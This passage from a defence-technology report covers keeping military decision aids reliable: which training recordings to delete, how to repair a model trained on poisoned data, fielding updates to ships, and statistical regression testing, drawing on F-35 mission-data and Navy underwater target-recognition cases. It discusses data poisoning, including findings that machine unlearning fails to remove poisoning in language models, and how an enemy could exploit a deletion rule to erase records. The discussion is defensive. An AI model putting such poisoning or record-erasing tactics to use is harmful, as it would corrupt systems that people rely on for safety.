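Cruz and colleagues advise against overwriting any training data unless disk space runs short, in which case "the oldest data would be overwritten first". Overwriting the oldest first works for daily backups, where a newer copy normally replaces an older one, but it is a poor rule for training data because a newer recording may show something quite different.

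Suppose a ship's archive holds 1,000 drone-swarm recordings, and the only four that show attacks are among the oldest 200. If the ship frees a fifth of the space by deleting the oldest recordings, it loses all four. Deleting 200 at random would have about a 41% chance of keeping all four and would almost certainly keep at least one. Either way, 800 recordings would remain, so a report on the archive's size would not reveal the loss.

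An enemy could also exploit the rule to erase a ship's record of earlier attacks without breaking into its network. If the ship has room for 500 recordings and the enemy flies ten harmless swarms past it each day, the ship will overwrite its whole archive in 50 days.

A better order of deletion starts with what staff can replace:

1. Exact duplicates, and resized images or other files that software can produce again.
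2. Recordings that staff have already copied to another site and restored from there in a trial.
3. Common events, by thinning them out. Keeping one harmless swarm in ten still shows what harmless swarms look like.

Analysts should keep recordings of attacks, near misses and unexplained events, whatever their age, along with anything on the manifest of a model in service. They should thin the rest at random rather than keep only what seems interesting, because they will sometimes fail to recognise an important event at the time, such as an enemy rehearsing.

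Old data can teach a model obsolete tactics, but developers can leave it out of the next training run instead of deleting it. Deletion should need two signatures because nobody can reverse it.

### Repairing a model that learned from bad data

Restoring the training data doesn't change a model that has already been trained on the corrupt copy. During training, each example adjusts the model's weights, and the size of each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones. No part of the trained model corresponds to a single example, so engineers can't simply find a bad example's contribution and subtract it. They also can't fix the trained model by outnumbering the bad examples with clean ones, because NSA guidance notes that this has to be done during training.

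To continue the earlier case, suppose developers trained version 8 of a threat model on 15 January, then trained version 9 on 1 March with recordings that someone had been poisoning since 20 February.

| Repair | Speed | Does it remove the poison? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to version 8 | Minutes to hours | Yes, if the poisoning began after 15 January | The model loses what it correctly learned after that date |
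| Retrain on clean data | Days to months | Yes, if the developers found all the bad data | Computing, staff time and a new round of tests |
| Machine unlearning | Usually between the two | Unreliably | Hidden effects may remain |

Rolling back to version 8 is the best immediate response if it still works with the rest of the aid. It may require an older data format, which is another reason to save its code and settings. Its users need to know which recent enemy tactics are missing from its training data. Developers can then retrain from the restored data and the checked updates.

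Machine unlearning methods remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining the whole model. In one approach, developers split the training data in advance into, say, ten parts, train a separate small model on each, and combine the models' outputs by vote. If one part contains bad data, they delete it and retrain only the model that used it, which takes about a tenth of the computation needed to retrain all ten. This removes the bad data's influence completely, but each model learns from less data and may be less accurate.

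How much retraining developers can avoid depends on where the bad examples are. If they assign examples to the ten parts at random, 250 poisoned documents will almost certainly reach all ten, and every model will need retraining. If they group the data by source and the poison came from one source, only one model needs retraining. However, grouping by source makes each model narrower, because it is trained on only some of the sources.

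Other methods adjust a finished model, for instance by training it further to give different answers on the bad examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models. They failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. Further training on clean data, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, is slightly more promising, but an office would not know when to stop. All these methods are at best a stopgap for a model that is too expensive to retrain.

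Repairs must also cover any models built on the affected one. In its guidance, the NSA warns that bad data can compromise these models too, and advises developers to track which data went into each line of models. If another team fine-tuned version 9 to recognise patrol boats, the poisoned data may have affected that model as well, and rolling back version 9 won't fix it.

### Ships and units with poor connections

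Cruz and colleagues note that most air and missile defence aids connect only to tactical systems and not to the internet. This makes them harder to attack but slower to repair. At an assumed satellite speed of two megabits a second, restoring 200 gigabytes takes more than nine days, while sending a 50-megabyte package of changes takes a little over three minutes.

A ship should therefore sail with a full, unalterable copy of the last approved version of its data, stored on a separate machine in a different compartment. The shore office can then send changes in small, signed, numbered packages. If package 41 never arrives, the ship's software can detect the gap and stop before applying package 42, which might depend on the missing one.

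A warning can reach ships immediately, even if a repair is days away, because a message telling them to stop using version 9, or listing 90 doubtful weapon ranges, is only a few kilobytes. While they wait for the repair, crews can go back to version 8 or treat those ranges as expired. The shore office needs to know which version each ship is running so it can tell which ships to warn.

The ship also creates data that exist nowhere else. If its crew saw a new missile on Tuesday, restoring the fleet's copy from Monday would erase the sighting. The crew should export the ship's own log before any restoration and replay its observations afterward, as staff ashore would replay theirs. Where the ship's data and the fleet's differ, the newer edit isn't necessarily right, so the aid should show both values with the dates of the observations until an analyst decides. In port, the crew should copy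 the ship's recordings ashore before freeing any space on board.

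## Re-testing before an update is fielded

Correcting a record, restoring a backup and retraining a model all change what a decision aid recommends, and each can break something that worked before. Cruz and colleagues therefore list testing updates among their remedies for corrupt data. But crews go on using the old data or model until the tests end. How much testing an update needs depends on what it changes and how bad the old version is.

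### Seven steps from update to release

An office can take an update through these steps in order, starting with the cheapest.

| Step | What testers do | A fault this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the format | Compare units, fields and the number of changed records with what the update should contain | A correction to 12 missile ranges that alters 12,000 records |
| 2. Replay past engagements | Run the old and new versions on the same recordings | The new version misses a missile that the old one identified |
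| 3. Test on later events | Use events from after the training data end | The model knows only last year's tactics |
| 4. Test rare and deceptive cases | Add decoys, jamming and small swarms that attack | The aid treats every small swarm as harmless |
| 5. Run beside the old version | Feed live data to both, but show crews only the old version's advice | The new version is too slow on a ship's computer |
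| 6. Release to a few units | Let selected crews use it and report problems | It fails with one type of radar |
| 7. Keep a way back | Leave the old version installed and practise returning to it | The old version can't read the new data format |

Replaying recorded data works well for testing identification, because the aid's answer doesn't change what the recorded object was. It works less well for testing recommended responses. If a ship turned away on the old aid's advice and the drones followed, the recording can't show what the drones would have done if the ship had fired. Testers need a simulation for that, and they have to check it against real events. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, warned in its 2019 annual report that a simulator for the F-35 fighter could mislead commanders and Congress unless testers validated it with flight data.

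Few recordings show real attacks, so testers have to make more cases by altering recordings or flying drones at a ship. These cases should include conditions that the training data lack. The National Academies' committee gives the example that a model trained without data from below-freezing weather would be inaccurate in the cold. The committee also expects testers to work closely with red teams so they can test against the deceptions those teams have discovered.

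During the side-by-side run, staff can concentrate on the cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 6.5% of contacts and a ship tracks 200 contacts a week (invented figures), staff would examine 13 cases a week. But a quiet month may contain no attacks, so agreement mostly shows that the new version treats harmless traffic as the old one did.

A release to a few units can also miss a rare fault. If a fault appears on average once in 200 days at sea (also an invented figure), three ships have a 36% chance of meeting it within 30 days, and ten ships have a 78% chance. The ships should differ in region and equipment, since three identical ships in the same waters would largely repeat one another's test. Commanders should write down before the release which results would require a return to the old version, because afterwards the people who built the new version will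 have reasons to wait for one more week of data.

### Why the test cases must be newer than the training data

Developers often split one archive at random, train a model on most of it and test the model on the rest. This test can't show how well the model handles conditions that have changed since the archive ended. If the archive ends in December and the enemy starts flying its drones much lower in February, the test set will contain no low-flying drones, and the model may score 94% whether or not it can recognise them.

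Dividing the archive at random also makes the test too easy. Two ships may have recorded the same swarm, and if one recording goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the model is tested on an event it was trained on. Developers should instead divide the archive by date and keep all recordings of one event in the same set.

The National Academies' committee recommends testing on hold-out data, which developers kept back from training, as a defence against some attacks. But examples held back at random from a poisoned archive are probably poisoned too. If the poisoning began in October, a test set from before October is more likely to expose it, so testers need old cases as well as new ones.

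Holding back the newest events for testing deprives the model of the most useful training data. Developers can instead train a model on data through November, test it on events from December, then retrain it with the same settings on everything through December. The retrained model will probably do at least as well on current tactics, but it hasn't been tested on later events. Running it alongside the model already in use provides that test, since every live contact is newer than the training data.

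Collecting enough new test cases is the harder problem. A command that confirms the outcomes of ten engagements a month would need six months to collect 59 new cases, and the enemy might change its tactics again in that time.

### How many trials without a failure

The number 59 comes from the same formula as the audit sample sizes, with failed trials in place of bad records. If the trials are independent, an aid that is less than 95% reliable has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59. Testers say that an aid that passes them all has shown 95% reliability at 95% confidence. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure.

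A test that allows no failures will also reject many good aids. One with a true reliability of 99% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials for 95% reliability | Trials for 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

If a test allows one failure in 93 trials, an aid that is 99% reliable passes 76% of the time, and a pass is as strong evidence of 95% reliability as 59 trials with no failures. Testers must choose the plan before they start. If they plan 59 trials, see a failure, and only then extend the test to 93, they give a bad aid an extra chance to pass.

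The assumption most likely to fail is that the test runs are independent. Suppose testers replay six recorded engagements ten times each, with slightly different noise. They have 60 runs, but if the aid handles an engagement correctly once, it will probably do so all ten times. The evidence is then closer to six trials, and six successes support a reliability of only about 61%.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. An aid that is exactly 95% reliable has about a 5% chance of passing all 59 trials. If developers submit ten such versions, each tested on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Reusing the same cases is worse, because developers will fix the particular errors they saw. A separate team should therefore keep some cases secret, replace those the developers have seen, and report how many versions failed before one passed.

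### Comparing the old model with the new one

Suppose testers replay 1,000 engagements. The old model gets 920 right and the new one gets 935, because the new model corrects 40 of the old model's errors but gets 25 engagements wrong that the old model got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 895 | 25 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 40 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 65 cases on which exactly one model was right. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to be a new error as a correction. The test squares the difference between the counts and divides by their sum:

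(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the improvement falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It would meet that standard with about 110 more cases in the same proportions. Treating the paired scores as two separate samples would make the test much less sensitive, giving a value of 1.67 on the same scale.

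Missing the 3.84 threshold isn't a good reason to reject the new model. The true difference is likely between about 0.1 percentage points worse and 3.1 points better. An office that must replace an ageing model mainly needs to know that the new one isn't worse, and the overall score is fairly good evidence of that.

The overall score is a poor basis for release, however, if the 25 new errors all concern one threat.

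| | Cases | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of sea-skimming missile | 50 | 45 (90%) | 20 (40%) |
| Everything else | 950 | 875 (92%) | 915 (96%) |

Both rows add up to the same 920 and 935. A ship with the new model would do better against most threats but would fail to identify this missile more than half the time. Collecting more cases in the same proportions would make the overall improvement statistically significant, but the ship would be no safer from the missile. Testers should therefore report the score for each threat and set a minimum score for the dangerous ones.

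Breaking the results down by threat creates false alarms. If testers examine 20 threats and apply a 5% test to each, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference even when the models are equally good. A person should therefore examine the failed cases before anyone rejects the update. If the 25 missed missiles all approached out of the sun, the developers have found a real fault. Small groups can also hide faults, because five right answers out of five on a rare threat support a reliability of only 55%.

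### F-35 mission data

Air forces have long had to update their threat files quickly and test them before use. Combat aircraft identify enemy radars by comparing incoming signals with these files, and an enemy can make a file obsolete by changing a signal. The F-35's threat files are part of its mission data load. According to DOT&E's 2019 report, the load controls how the sensors search and contains the parameters for identifying what they detect, including friendly radars. An error in it can therefore make the aircraft mislabel a radar or search for it in the wrong way.

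The contractor, Lockheed Martin, produces a first set of loads with each software version for early testing. The US Reprogramming Laboratory in Florida then builds the loads that pilots will use, one for testing and training and one for each region where the aircraft might fight. Its staff test each load against simulated radar signals, and the process is also meant to include flights on test aircraft. The laboratory then sends the load electronically to operational units.

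Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* describes how aircraft bring back sensor data from their flights. Engineers at reprogramming centres in the United States use the data to work out what has changed and decide whether the change is significant enough for an update. This keeps trivial changes out of the test queue, and a decision aid's maintainers could screen changes the same way.

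The laboratory has struggled to keep up. DOT&E reported that during the aircraft's original development, it took several months to create, test and verify a new load for each region. Better tools arrived in 2018. During an emergency exercise in 2019, laboratory staff worked around the clock until they had modified a load and uploaded it for delivery. They had kept to business hours for a less urgent exercise in 2016.

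Faster tools didn't make the tests realistic. In 2019 each of the laboratory's two test lines went from three high-quality signal generators to eight, but the F-35 programme's own 2014 study had recommended 16 to 20. With eight, staff could not simulate several modern missile systems and the background of other radars at once, so a load could pass in the laboratory and still fail in flight when many radars were operating. Flight tests might have revealed such a failure, but DOT&E wrote in its 2020 report that the programme office had recently reduced or ended their funding, leaving only laboratory tests that DOT&E considered inadequate.

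The order of testing was another weakness. The programme planned new aircraft software every six months, with the mission data to follow after the software's flight tests, so pilots would receive a combination that nobody had flown together. DOT&E suggested supplying a partly verified data load during the flight tests so that the data and the software could mature together. An office that updates a threat database and a model on separate schedules has the same problem and should test the pair that crews will use.

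The software itself shows what happens without enough regression testing.

| F-35 software version | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | First test flight to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30R04 | 4 | 12 | About 13 months |
| 30R05 | 4 | At least 7 | Never released |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months |

The programme sent an early form of 30R04 to the field after six months, and combat units found several faults in it. DOT&E's 2021 chapter on the aircraft, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, says that the programme had not given its development testers enough money for full regression tests. That year the programme lengthened the cycle from six months to a year. But version 30R08 was so unstable that operational testers stopped work on it in February 2024, according to DOT&E's annual report for that fiscal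 year.

According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* chapter in the March 2026 annual report, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the 30R08 aircraft software during the 2025 fiscal year, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E attributes to inadequate integration and regression testing. The chapter doesn't cover mission data, so it isn't evidence that mission data loads are still slow.

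The Air Force is trying to speed up these updates. It created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in 2021, and rapid reprogramming is one of the wing's three missions, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one of the wing's squadrons helped halve the production time for an update to a Marine Corps F-35. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes the wing's trial of a new process meant to fit wartime schedules.

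### Project AMMO and underwater target recognition

The US Navy has shortened a similar cycle for the target-recognition models that its unmanned underwater vehicles use to look for mines. Updating a model could previously take six months. The seabed differs from place to place, and an official quoted by Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers, contrasts the floor of the Red Sea with the floor off Hawaii. The official adds that enemy tactics keep changing.

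Project AMMO is a joint effort by the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military. They gave prototype agreements to five companies in 2022 (Verdict, 2024). According to DIU's *Arize Ai*, the software had to monitor models in use, bring data back from the vehicles, retrain the models, convert them for the vehicles' hardware, and let staff validate and redeploy them. Testers need to repeat their checks after the conversion, because fitting a model onto a small processor can change its outputs.

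Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that in an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy cut the time for an update by 97%, from six months to a few days. A 97% cut would leave between five and six days. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* claims a larger gain, from 12 months to 6 days for retraining and from 6 months to 6 days for deployment. Domino is a supplier with an interest in the result, so the Navy's figure seems safer. The project has continued, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports a $16.5 million award to Domino.

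These figures measure speed, not accuracy. A model that the Navy retrains in six days may find more mines in the Red Sea but fewer of the types it used to recognise off Hawaii. Testers could hold back the latest Red Sea survey from training to measure the improvement, and run the model on old Hawaiian surveys to check for losses. Most of this testing can run overnight if people have already labelled the images, so a fast retraining cycle depends on having the test library ready before retraining starts.

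The Navy could also keep a separate model for each sea, much as the F-35 carries a separate load for each region. A bad update would then affect only one region, and retraining for the Red Sea could not damage the model for Hawaii. But each model would need its own tests, and a vehicle with the wrong model might do worse than one with a general model.

### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. DOT&E evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met that standard. The directive also calls for regression tests after a system is changed, to check that critical safety features still work. It doesn't cover decision aids, although the same requirements would make sense for them.

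The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101 of December 2024, is more relevant because it isn't limited to weapons. It may change soon, as DOT&E says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it and its partners will "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. DOT&E also plans to keep using statistical methods to design tests and judge whether they are adequate. Congress has separately ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models, in section 1533 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing before that framework is ready.

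The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, covers AI across defence and throughout a system's life. It therefore applies to a retrained model in a decision aid even if no weapon is attached. Because the directive is general, it leaves the number of trials and the choice of test cases to each programme. A programme can comply and still test on data as old as the training set, so it needs its own written standard for both.

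### Cuts to the test office and the push for speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using support contractors. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that the cut would damage independent oversight. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. In it he argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than deploying imperfect models.

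GAO's 2026 review of 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes independently supports the complaint about slowness, describing slow, linear development that earlier reforms failed to change. DOT&E now also supports faster fielding. Its 2026 report proposes combining the tests that contractors, developers and operational testers used to run separately, and using data from every stage of a system's life. Combining tests can save months without removing any tests, provided the operational testers can still publish a judgement that the developer dislikes.

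The F-35's history suggests that testers don't cause most of the delay. Software version 30R08 took more than 45 months because it kept failing, and the fault would have existed even if no one had looked for it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, has an interest in showing that its work is useful, but combat units also found faults in the early release of 30R04, and they had no reason to favour the test office. With fewer testers, operational units would probably discover more of these faults themselves.

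Delaying an update for testing can lead to deaths when the old version is bad enough. Suppose an enemy introduces a new missile, and the old model misses 30 of every 100. A sound update would miss 10, but an untested one has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would make it miss 90 (all figures are invented). Releasing the update immediately would result in an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14 misses per 100, less than half the old model's 30. If the old model missed only 12, waiting for the tests would be better.

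The average does not account for the danger that a hidden fault would affect every ship at the same time. A commander could reduce that danger by giving the untested version to half the ships in a group and leaving the old one on the rest. This argument does not support an office that is replacing a model merely because a newer one has appeared. Thirty days may be enough to replay thousands of old cases, but it leaves little time to gather new ones or see how crews use the model.

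### Matching the test to the change

Fast updates and slow tests conflict most when every update goes through the same process. The correction of a typing error in a missile's range then waits behind a new model, or a new model gets only the brief check meant for such a correction. The times below are rough targets for an office that already has its recordings and test cases ready.

| Change | What it can break | Tests before release | Target time |
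|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected record | Recommendations that use the record | Format check, a second person's approval, and a comparison of recommendations before and after | Hours |
| A new threat type in the reference data | Identification of similar enemy, friendly and civilian systems | The same checks, replays of every similar system, and a laboratory or live trial | Days |
| A retrained model | Anything the model does | All seven steps | Weeks |

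The most useful test of a corrected record is to compare the aid's recommendations with the old and new values. If an analyst changes a missile's range from 120 to 180 kilometres, software can rerun the last month's contacts with both values. Some launchers between those distances should become threats, and nothing else should change. If recommendations about aircraft also change, another part of the aid was using the record in a way nobody expected, and the correction needs a longer test.

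Adding a new threat type can cause similar systems to be misidentified. Suppose an enemy radar transmits between 9.1 and 9.3 gigahertz, and a friendly radar transmits at 9.25 (invented values). A new entry based on frequency alone would identify the enemy radar correctly but could also label the friendly one as hostile. Testers would discover this by replaying a few recordings of the friendly radar, but not by replaying a hundred of the enemy radar. They should therefore choose most of their test cases from systems that resemble the new threat.

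A retrained model needs the full sequence because it can lose old skills as it learns new ones, even if developers only fine-tuned it on a handful of examples. A new model from a commercial supplier also needs the full sequence. The office usually can't tell when that model's training data end, so it should test the model with questions about events after its public release, which the model can answer only from the documents it retrieves.

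In an emergency, an office can release an update early but restrict what it does. For example, a new model that has passed only the replays could add warnings to the old model's list but not remove any. The crew would see more false alarms, but a fault in the new model could not hide a threat that the old one had found. Permission to use the new model this way should expire on a fixed date unless the remaining tests are complete. Without that deadline, the temporary version may stay in service for years.

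Small corrections that each pass a brief check may still interact badly as they accumulate, so the office should replay its full set of engagements every month against the current data.

The developer shouldn't decide which row of the table applies, since a developer who is behind schedule has a reason to call a retrained model a minor correction. Software can classify most updates. If the hash of the model file has changed, the update needs all seven steps. If only reference data have changed but more than, say, 1% of the replayed recommendations differ, a tester has to approve the update before it goes out.
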